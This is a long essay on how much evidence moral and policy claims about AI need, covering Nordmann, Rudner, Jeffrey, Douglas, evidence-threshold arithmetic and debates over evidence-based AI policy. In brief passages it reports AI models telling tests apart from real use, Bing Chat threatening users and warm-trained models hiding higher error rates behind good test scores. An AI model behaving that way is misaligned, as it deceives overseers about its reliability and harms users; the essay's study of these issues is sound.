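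One of Nordmann's examples of a reversed burden of proof concerns AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming AI was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He therefore thought it important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann accused him of treating two outcomes as equally probable just because neither was certain. It is easy to read Bostrom that way, but he concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, and a 5% chance can deserve that. Nordmann also called the prospect incredible, which few people would say now that AI systems have proved famous conjectures. But AI's later success does not show that Bostrom gave good grounds in 2006, so Nordmann's objection to his reasoning still stands.

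Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. For new technologies he recommends "vision assessment", asking how credible a promise is and whether the technology would solve a problem people acknowledge. He also argues that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than they are. That argument is about human enhancement, and the case for or against near-term AI work does not depend on it.

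Nordmann's call for attention to present technology gives defenders of near-term AI work only limited support, because he wants people to examine that technology, and they may not like what they find. His example is deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. His critique also counts against justifying today's tools by the general intelligence they will supposedly lead to.

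### Replies in defence of speculation

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, de Jong (2025) counts her among the scholars who defend thinking about possible futures. Roache argues that what is at stake in a scenario matters more than how speculative it is, and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable. If a possible harm is a thousand times as bad as a present one, even a 1% chance of it gives an expected harm ten times as great as the present one.

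The arithmetic is right, but somebody has to defend the 1%, and De Jong notes that early in a technology's development the probabilities may be unknown. Nordmann and Rip accept that ethics has always used hypothetical cases, but they object to how ethicists divided their attention. Ethicists were writing about machines that read thoughts while mostly overlooking brain implants that already changed moods and remote monitoring that was likely to change how patients deal with doctors. To the argument that it is better to be prepared, they reply that preparation also takes time and resources from other work. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that extreme examples can be legitimate tests of a moral theory that is supposed to hold everywhere, but that unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify in applied ethics and can do harm by diverting attention. Grunwald, who studies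 how societies assess technology, accepts speculation if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, though he would not call the result applied ethics.

The history of genetics suggests that early ethical work can be useful even when forecasts fail. In 1999 Francis Collins, a leader of the Human Genome Project, described a medical visit in 2010 at which a young patient would have a battery of genetic tests and get preventive drugs based on the results. King and colleagues report that medicine had not reached that point by 2010. But the project had dedicated 5% of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions, including how employers and health insurers might use genetic information, and this work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws. In nanotechnology, by contrast, the idea that tiny self-copying machines might turn the world into "grey goo" dominated public perception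 for years, and King and colleagues think it probably took attention from questions such as whether nanomaterials are toxic.

The genetics case supports something like the "regardless" claim, because the work was useful even though the dates were wrong. But it is only one case, and the work concerned identifiable decisions by employers and insurers.

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), most of them researchers at Google, offer a more recent defence in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which examines AI agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user. They call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics". It is speculative because the technologies often do not exist yet, but it aims to be empirically rigorous by drawing on evidence about the technology, its users and the institutions around them. They argue that anyone who waits to be sure of the outcome will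 probably be too late to intervene. This is one side of a dilemma named after David Collingridge. Early on, people know too little about a technology to steer it well, and by the time they know enough, it has become hard to change.

Gabriel and colleagues had better grounds for their "if" than the nanotechnology writers had. The first assistants of this kind had appeared in late 2023, and large companies were adding them to platforms with billions of users. As of December 2026, people use AI agents for long and demanding tasks, so an ethicist who had waited for certainty would have had little time. Gabriel and colleagues also acknowledge that their work contains many empirical conjectures, which experiments and the involvement of affected people could clarify. Most of the team worked for a company that builds such assistants, which is another reason to want those experiments.

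De Jong proposes matching the method to the technology's maturity. She borrows the nine-level technology readiness scale that NASA developed, which runs from basic research to a product on the market. At levels 1 to 3, she recommends studying what people hope for and promise, and who gets to shape those hopes. From level 4, when engineers have something to test, ethicists can start assessing likely consequences, and by levels 7 to 9 this should be most of their work. She finds that quantum ethics does the reverse. The debate concentrates on the outcomes of quantum computers, which she places at the lowest levels, and neglects quantum sensors, which are close to use.

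On this scheme, ethicists should judge the stroke software by its effects on patients, and should ask who is promising general intelligence and why. But applying the scheme requires a view of how mature a technology is, which is what people dispute about general intelligence. De Jong also allows for an exception. A large quantum computer could break widely used encryption, so it may make sense to prepare for that now, provided that the expectations behind it are realistic and well supported. A severe enough risk from general intelligence could also qualify, but the person who raises it would then need to provide evidence about the technology.

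### Weizenbaum and McCarthy, 1976

Moral appeals against AI work can lack evidence too. According to RAND's review *A Computer and Its Man*, Weizenbaum wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to show that computers ought not to do certain things and that researchers ought not to do certain kinds of research. He especially opposed psychotherapy by computer, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was trying to develop, and called such work obscene.

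In notes from March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements in his book and later contradicted them. He thought the book's attack on analysing living things as interacting parts would rule out medicine if taken literally, but he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it that way. Ben Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, praised McCarthy's review but sent him notes on what was good in the book (Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*). Kuipers thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations".

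Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, replied on 16 April that McCarthy had misread him. He had claimed that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. He had not said that computers could never reason as powerfully as people, and in fact saw no way to put a limit on their intelligence. McCarthy answered two days later that people who are deaf and blind have very unusual experience, yet develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's.

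Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, which he thought would do unacceptable harm to human culture. He compared this to surgery, writing that after years of treating patients as objects to cut and sew, many surgeons come to see everybody that way, including themselves. McCarthy wanted a definition of "obscenity" that would let a graduate student know how to avoid it. He also proposed debating whether it was immoral to try to write a psychiatric program if its makers took the usual medical precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects.

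A trial of that kind could show whether patients got better, but it would address Weizenbaum's main worry only if the researchers also asked whether patients had come to see themselves differently. His prediction that they would could be tested, but he supported it only by analogy with surgeons. If the trial found that patients recovered and also thought less of themselves, the two men would still have had to decide for themselves which mattered more.

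Weizenbaum offered better evidence about speech recognition, which the Pentagon's research agency was funding. He predicted that governments would use it for snooping, and cited a *New York Times* report from August 1975 that the National Security Agency was intercepting virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He inferred that only technical limits kept telephone calls out of the operation. He could have been wrong, but this was a factual claim that McCarthy could dispute.

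McCarthy conceded several points. He agreed to cut a sentence linking the book to the new left unless he could put it more clearly. He had called science the main source of knowledge, and Weizenbaum asked whether science was how he knew who his father was. McCarthy admitted the misstatement and changed his claim to science being the main reliable source of general knowledge, though this still did not satisfy him. He also thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature and knew of no candidate he would support, so the two men were closer on the practical question than their tone suggests. Weizenbaum conceded less. He agreed that psychotherapy is sometimes appropriate and that surgeons need some psychological distance while operating, and he accepted that people might understand his belief about machine therapy and still disagree with it.

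Part of the quarrel was over words, and Weizenbaum ended his response with "No wonder we talk past one another." They agreed about lobotomy but differed over what to call a cure. Weizenbaum wrote that lobotomy "cures" certain mental disorders at a terrible price, whereas McCarthy preferred to say that it doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. When Weizenbaum attacked "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", McCarthy said he did not understand the phrase. McCarthy's own concern about power was that critics would gain the authority to approve or forbid research.

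### General intelligence as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and fourteen colleagues (2025) make a similar demand for clear terms and evidence, this time of people who want to build general intelligence. They identify six "traps" that keep the field from choosing its goals well, and they think talk of AGI makes each trap worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
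|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and assume that they share a goal | Researchers, companies and journalists use "AGI" for different things |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to refute | Researchers call a model's linking of objects to their visual context "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a choice of values as a technical matter | A definition of "universal intelligence" leaves out which abilities are worth having |
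| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck selects the goal | Teams chase top benchmark scores that poorly predict performance in use |
| Generality debt | Builders rely on a tool's flexibility to put off hard decisions | Nobody can define normal operating conditions for a system meant to do anything |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Only a few organisations can afford the computing power for leading research |

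Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. "Reduce the time between a stroke patient's scan and treatment" is specific because a hospital can measure whether it has happened, whereas "make progress toward AGI" is too vague unless somebody says what would count as a lack of progress. They also show that even one company can have two definitions of AGI. OpenAI publicly defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied it to at least $100 billion in profits.

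The paper considers keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, and concedes that this might work. It rejects the idea mainly because people want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and because the term carries so much hype. It is a position paper that draws on a large literature about weak methods in AI research, but it does not measure whether teams that aim at AGI do worse science than teams that don't.

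If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That wording can create an illusion of consensus too, because people disagree about what benefits them. They respond that there are established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients. This answer is more convincing for a hospital tool with known users than for a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users. Their position supports near-term work only when it has a specific aim and evidence that it achieves that aim, so being near-term is not enough to justify a project.

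### The reply that "regardless" makes no forecast

A defender of the "regardless" claim has a good reply to much of this. Nordmann criticised people who say "if this technology comes, then we must act now" and forget the "if". The "regardless" claim has the form "whether or not it comes, we should carry on". Like the dominance argument behind it, it contains no prediction of when general intelligence will arrive, so it needs no evidence about dates.

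The reply refutes the charge that the defender relies on an unstated forecast about general intelligence. But the numbers in the earlier table of outcomes are right only if the stroke software helps patients and does little harm, and both claims need evidence. Suppose the software sends so many healthy people for needless tests that it does more harm than good. Proceeding might then be worse than holding back by 2 if general intelligence is near and by 5 if it is far. Since holding back is better in both cases, the hospital should stop using the software, and this conclusion needs no forecast of dates either.

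In one respect, the "regardless" claim needs more evidence than a claim tied to a date. Someone who is confident that general intelligence is fifty years away only has to show that the work does good in that case, but someone who says the date makes no difference has to show that the work does good, with acceptable harm, whether general intelligence is near or far. This may be easy for the stroke software, because a hospital can learn within a year or two whether patients are better off, but it is much harder for a company's next large language model.

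### Striking out the moral words

There is a simple way to find out how much evidence a moral appeal needs. Take the sentence, strike out the moral words, and write down the factual claims that the speaker must be relying on. Then ask what finding would count against each of them. Applied to "responsible work on beneficial AI should proceed however far off true machine intelligence is", with the stroke software as the example, the result might look like this:

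| Wording | Factual claim behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "beneficial" | Patients get treated sooner, and fewer are left disabled | A trial in working hospitals finds no difference |
| "responsible" | The team tests each version and withdraws any that fails | A version stays in use after staff report missed strokes |
| "should proceed" | The money would not do more good elsewhere | Faster ambulances prevent more disability for the same cost |
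| "however far off" | The software is worth having on any timetable and does not alter the timetable | General-purpose systems replace it before it repays its cost, or its methods turn out to speed up work on them |

Some words mix fact and judgement, so their factual part has to be stated separately. "Safe" might become "fewer than one missed stroke in a thousand scans", though the team would still have to argue that this rate is acceptable. Weizenbaum's "obscene" becomes the claim that patients treated by a program come to see themselves as objects. The moral words are then needed again, because facts alone cannot settle how to weigh disability against false alarms, or whether a cure is worth a loss of self-respect.

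Some ethical statements contain no factual claim once the moral words are removed. One example is the first Asilomar principle, on aiming research at beneficial intelligence, which leaves nothing that a trial or survey could check. The aim is reasonable, but a laboratory that has signed up to it still has to show that its work benefits anyone.

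## How moral stakes can change the amount of evidence needed

A laboratory can never prove with certainty that its work is beneficial. How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences if the claim is wrong, and that is a moral question as well as a factual one. In a debate about science that began in the late 1940s, philosophers worked out how moral considerations can set this standard without serving as evidence themselves.

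### Rudner on accepting a hypothesis

Suppose one inspector samples a batch of a drug and finds no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, while another samples a batch of belt buckles and finds no defects. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that we would want to be much surer about the drug. He generalised the example into an argument about all of science:

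1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

Others had already argued that values enter science through scientists' prejudices and their choice of problems. Rudner thought these arguments were weak because an opponent could reply that scientists choose a problem before the research begins, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it. His own argument is harder to answer because it concerns the point at which a scientist draws a conclusion.

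The decision about how much evidence to require is easiest to see in statistics. A researcher who tests for an effect at the 5% level accepts that, when there is no effect, the test will still report one about one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook that gave 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels and said there was "nothing sacred" about them. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* discusses the choice of level in studies that give animals dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to see whether it causes cancer. A stricter level produces fewer false positives, in which researchers blame dioxin for cancers it did not cause, but more false negatives, in which they miss cancers it did cause. To reduce both errors at once, they need a better experiment, such as one with more animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis "inductive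 risk".

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He did not know whether they had consciously considered this. Douglas reports in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that several of them realised the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that Hans Bethe investigated and found the probability infinitesimally small. Few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of the danger, so the physicists had to decide themselves whether the risk was small enough.

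### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956) agreed in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. He concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead work out how probable they are, leaving other people to decide what to do about them.

His main example was a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample find no active virus, which makes it probable, but not certain, that the whole batch is safe. That probability might be high enough for inoculating pet monkeys but too low for inoculating children, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who will receive it. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will therefore apply the wrong standard for either the doctor or the vet. Always using the strictest standard does not solve this, because it denies the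 vet vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist gives both of them the probability instead, each can make the right decision.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account does not look much like science as people know it, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

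Douglas argues that scientists make value judgments before they have a probability to report. In a study published in 1978, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and disagreed about how many rats had cancer. Whoever labels a doubtful slide risks either a false alarm or a missed tumour, and the label affects every later calculation. One industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less potent and contributed to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

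The stroke team has a similar problem, because someone must decide whether a faint mark on a scan counts as a stroke before anyone can count the strokes the software missed. Still, Jeffrey's advice is good where people can follow it. A hospital and a funder of safety research can reasonably make different decisions from the same forecast of general intelligence, as long as the forecaster explains what would count as general intelligence and how they arrived at the probabilities.

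### Reasons to believe and standards of proof

In the later *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for a choice. A scientist may legitimately study strokes because she cares about stroke patients, or reject an experiment because it would make monkeys suffer. In an indirect role, a value helps determine whether the evidence is sufficient, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas argues that moral and social values should play only the indirect role when scientists assess evidence. If they played a direct role there, people could accept that a drug is safe because they want it to be.

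The distinction shows why a worthy aim should not be treated as evidence. Someone who argues "Strokes do terrible harm, so the software probably works" gives a value the direct role. Someone who argues "Strokes do terrible harm, so we should try the software on fairly modest evidence" gives it the indirect role, which may be reasonable. Both care about the patients and may want the hospital to go ahead, but the second can admit that the software may well fail.

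Other philosophers have objected that the distinction is hard to apply because people's reasoning is often hidden, sometimes even from themselves. Douglas suggests looking at how people respond to new evidence. If someone uses values only to set the standard of evidence, then evidence that reduces the uncertainty should change what they claim. Someone whose claims never change either cares enormously about one kind of error and hardly at all about the other, or is using values in place of evidence. Douglas thinks others can reasonably reject that person's conclusions in either case, unless they share those priorities.

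Kevin Elliott, another philosopher, would give values a larger role. He argues that a scientist who needs a quick answer may choose a fast test over a more accurate one, provided that the scientist discloses the choice. This is a sensible policy for choosing tests, but urgency does not make a fast test more accurate, so anyone who uses its result still needs to know how often it is wrong.

### The evidence threshold

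How much evidence is enough to act on a claim depends on how bad each possible error would be, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose somebody has to decide whether to act on a claim with probability p of being true. Let A be the loss from acting if the claim is false, and B the loss from not acting if it is true. Both losses are measured against what the right choice would have achieved, so the loss is zero for acting on a true claim or ignoring a false one.

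Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × A. Not acting is a mistake only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × B. Acting is the better choice when

(1 − p) × A < p × B.

Adding p × A to both sides gives A < p × (A + B), and dividing by A + B gives

p > A / (A + B).

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold, the probability a claim must exceed before it is right to act on it. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be measured in pounds or in years of healthy life, as long as both use the same unit.

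If A is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. If the costs are the other way round, it is 0.9. A claim with a probability of 0.3 is then worth acting on in one case but not in the other:

| | A | B | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a true claim is worse | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Act |
| Acting on a false claim is worse | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 | Do not act |

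Douglas gives two real examples of this pattern. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent person. Given the costs in the table, doctors should treat a patient who has a 30% chance of a heart attack, and a jury should acquit a defendant who has a 30% chance of being guilty. The doctors can still believe that the patient is probably not having a heart attack, because the stakes change what they should do without changing the 30% probability.

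An example from Jeffrey shows how far the stakes can move the threshold for acting. A skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break, which is a probability of 0.8 that it will hold. If falling in would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the threshold is 0.5 and the skater should go out. If falling in would be 99 times as bad as missing the skating, the threshold is 0.99 and the skater should stay on the shore, although the ice is just as likely to hold as before.

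The formula leaves out the possibility of waiting for more evidence. Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence might move the probability across the threshold and the delay would not do too much harm. If the probability is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, a study that could lower the probability no further than 0.15 would not affect the decision. The formula also assumes, as dominance reasoning does, that acting does not change how likely the claim is to be true.

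Weighing the stakes of a decision also requires a probability, and sometimes nobody can defend one. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule called minimax: choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If acting could lose at most 1 and not acting could lose as much as 9, minimax favours acting however weak the evidence is. Jeffrey called the rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since following it means behaving as if nature were out to hurt us. He thought that much caution was sometimes warranted, but that nobody had explained how to recognise when. People who say that AI policy should plan for the worst case need such an explanation.

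### Claims of benefit and claims of danger

The formula applies to claims that AI work is beneficial. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that the stroke software finds strokes as reliably as a radiologist does. It could run the software alongside radiologists who still read every scan. If the claim is false, this wastes some time, which we can count as a harm of 1. If the claim is true, doing without the software delays treatment for some patients, which we can count as 4. The threshold is 0.2, so the hospital should go ahead. Alternatively, it could let the software rule out strokes on its own. If the claim is false, doctors will send people home with untreated strokes, which might count as 36. With the harm from delayed treatment still at 4, the threshold is 0.9, so the hospital should refuse. Whether there is enough evidence that the software works therefore depends on how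 the hospital plans to use it.

The same reasoning applies to claims of danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new language model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If adding safeguards to a harmless model would do 1 unit of harm, and leaving them off a dangerous one would do 99, the company should add them because the threshold is 1%. If abandoning a harmless model would do 50 units of harm, the threshold for abandoning it is about 34%, well above 5%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies reasoning in roughly this way. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. The companies had not shown that the models were dangerous, but they did not need to do so to justify adding safeguards.

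Arguments for continuing a project and arguments for stopping it have to use the same estimates of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a project is either beneficial or harmful, and continuing a harmful one would be nine times as bad as stopping a beneficial one. Then people should continue only if the probability of benefit is above 90%, which means stopping once the probability of harm passes 10%. Nobody can consistently require a 90% probability of benefit before continuing and also a 90% probability of harm before stopping, because at even odds they could do neither.

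Arguments about who has the burden of proof are therefore often arguments about how bad each mistake would be. Somebody who wants harm to be 90% certain before a project stops implies that stopping it wrongly would be nine times as bad as continuing it wrongly. That may be true of the stroke software, but it is much harder to believe of a model that might help someone start an epidemic. Stating the ratio lets people argue about whether it is right.

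### Choosing a cost to fit the conclusion

The stakes can also have too much influence on a decision. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates meets an argument that it is impossible to learn anything by inquiry, and answers partly that we shall be better and braver if we inquire anyway. Jeffrey reads this as a reasonable bet, because knowledge is worth so much that inquiry is justified even if it will probably fail. "For amusement" he put the value of knowledge at 1,000, and found that it was rational to inquire even if the chance of success was only 0.001. He noticed the same pattern in Pascal's wager, which recommends faith in God because so much is at stake. In such cases, Jeffrey observed, "faith" means committing oneself to a course of action, which does not require believing the claim.

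But the 1,000 was arbitrary, and with 10 in its place the chance of success would have to be at least one in ten. Arguments about AI can depend on arbitrary numbers in the same way. An opponent of AI work might put the harm from a catastrophe at a million and the harm from stopping at 1, so that a probability of about one in a million is enough to justify stopping. A supporter might answer that stopping would deprive humanity of cures for most diseases, and put that harm at a million too. The threshold then rises to 0.5, although neither of them has learned anything new about AI.

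Assigning a very large number to a possible harm can be justified, because some mistakes would be a million times worse than others. Igniting the atmosphere with the first nuclear test would have been one of them. Because the harm would have been so great, physicists calculated its probability with great care and found it low enough to go ahead. Someone who cites an enormous harm as a reason not to estimate its probability is doing the opposite of what those physicists did.

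Counting the stakes twice is also a mistake. Suppose the chance that a system is dangerous is 5% and the threshold for acting, which already takes the stakes into account, is 10%. The high stakes are then no reason to assume that the chance is greater than 5%. Supporters of AI make the same mistake if they accept weak evidence of a benefit because the benefit would be large, and then describe it as likely.

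A good safeguard is to calculate how unequal the costs would have to be to justify acting. If a claim has probability p, acting is right when the cost of a missed danger, B, is more than (1 − p)/p times the cost of a false alarm, A. That ratio is about 2.3 when p is 0.3 and 99 when p is 0.01. People who cannot agree on a figure for the cost of a missed danger may still agree that it is more than 2.3 times the cost of a false alarm. Evidence can also inform part of the cost estimate. For example, a hospital can use it to estimate how many patients an unreliable scanner program would harm.

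### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same choice between two kinds of error. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma" in a report that drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. These two harms are A and B in the formula. The report makes no policy recommendations and does not estimate which harm is larger, so the dilemma alone is not a reason to act or to wait.

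Some of the report's findings suggest that waiting will not automatically produce the missing evidence. Tests before release are a poor guide to what happens afterwards. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Companies keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, and outsiders may be unable to examine the most capable systems at all.

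The evidence for AI risks is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms such as AI-generated fake media. For risks from future, more capable systems, it consists of laboratory studies, models and theoretical argument. Someone who accepts only evidence of harm that has already happened will take the existing harms seriously and ignore the future risks, however bad the consequences of being wrong.

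### Demands for evidence as a means of delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that people have often used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who turned against the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They also quote California governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. They compare his statement with three similar ones. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. A group of members of Congress made the third statement in opposing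 the California bill.

The resemblance is a good reason to be suspicious, but it does not show that anyone is wrong about AI. Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. A list of fears that came to little, such as the "grey goo" of nanotechnology, would make the people who asked for evidence look wise. Green's "always" is too strong, since a demand for proof sometimes stops a bad policy. The tobacco and climate cases do show that people with a financial interest can ask for more evidence indefinitely. A fair way to tell whether somebody is doing this is to ask what evidence would be enough.

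Their other argument is more persuasive because it does not depend on anyone's motives. They say the available evidence about AI is biased, so a policy that relies only on existing evidence will overlook some risks. One source of bias is that companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat sometimes threatened users in early 2023. Some effects are also much harder to measure than others. It is fairly easy to stop a language model from openly insulting a group, but the model may keep subtler prejudices that a simple test will miss. A good record can also be misleading when disasters are rare. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

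Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule will produce the missing evidence.

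The threshold formula supports this distinction. If a government makes companies register their largest models and the models turn out to be harmless, the companies have filled in some unnecessary forms, so A is small and a modest probability of danger is enough. A mistaken ban on training such models would do far more harm, so a ban needs correspondingly better evidence unless the danger it averts is also far greater.

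Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that produce evidence. They include:

- a government institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems;
- registration of the most advanced models;
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders;
- reports on how people use a system after its release, and on serious incidents;
- protection for whistleblowers;
- letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers.

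When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the European Union had adopted 14 of the 15 measures at least in part, and the United Kingdom had adopted only the institute. None of the seven had adopted the comparison of documents in court. They concede that paperwork is a burden, though major developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding items. Some worry that such rules might lead to stricter ones, but they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people that stricter rules were needed.

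Bengio and colleagues report that the European Union has since published a code of practice on evaluating and reducing the risks of the most advanced models, and that California now has a law requiring transparency about safety plans and incidents. They consider it too early to say whether these rules reduce harm. Whether they do is a fair test of the case for process rules, which would be weak if companies produced documents that nobody used.

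### How far the two sides agree

One of the main articles Casper and colleagues criticize is a 2024 piece by 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. The researchers wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks concerned should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues objected that the article's four milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been reached. They also found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose.

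The sentence about a high standard is also incomplete. A highly committal policy has a large A, which raises the threshold, but the threshold also depends on B. If a wrong policy and doing nothing about a real danger would each cause 10 units of harm, the threshold is 0.5. If doing nothing would instead cause 90 units, the threshold is 0.1, even though the policy is just as committal. The standard should be high only when acting by mistake would be much worse than failing to act.

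The group moved closer to its critics' position the following year. The same 17 researchers and three others warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and several disclosed their ties to companies. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to tell the public more about safety, monitor harms after release, and protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith. These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 goals. Both groups think governments should help produce evidence as well as wait for it. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

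The two papers still differ in emphasis. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, is most concerned that AI has no established way for experts to work out what they agree on. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet basic facts about how people use AI remained unknown. He wants the conference to learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports use standard terms for degrees of likelihood and record dissent. This resembles Jeffrey's proposal that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Casper and colleagues worry more about which risks researchers study and who pays the researchers. A consensus among the same researchers might not correct these problems. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends on industry money but believes it can manage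 the conflict of interest.

The two groups also differ over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build. People can make progress without settling that by agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives. The larger group recommended such "if-then" plans because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. Some companies have made commitments of this kind, for example to tighten security if a model could substantially help novices make biological weapons. An advance commitment makes it harder to raise the standard of proof when the evidence is inconvenient. But a company can still decide afterwards how much evidence it needs because, as Bengio and colleagues note, these commitments typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power.

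## How far off general intelligence is, and whether small steps lead to it

Well-informed people predict that general intelligence will arrive anywhere from 2027 to after 2075. They disagree about how fast progress will be, but also about what would count as general intelligence, so their dates mean little until they define it.

### What would count as arrival

Two groups with opposite expectations about AI have agreed on a demanding definition of "strong AGI". In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. That November, members of both groups set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI as something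 like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

By this standard, software that read brain scans better than any radiologist would still be a narrow tool. A strong AGI could read the scans one month and take over the hospital's finances the next, learning the new job as a very able manager would.

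Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they doubt that enlarging a language model in a laboratory can produce it. They think the system would have to learn from real work, which would limit how fast it could improve. Someone who accepts this will expect strong AGI later than someone who thinks a company could build it in-house, even if the two agree about everything that happens inside the company.

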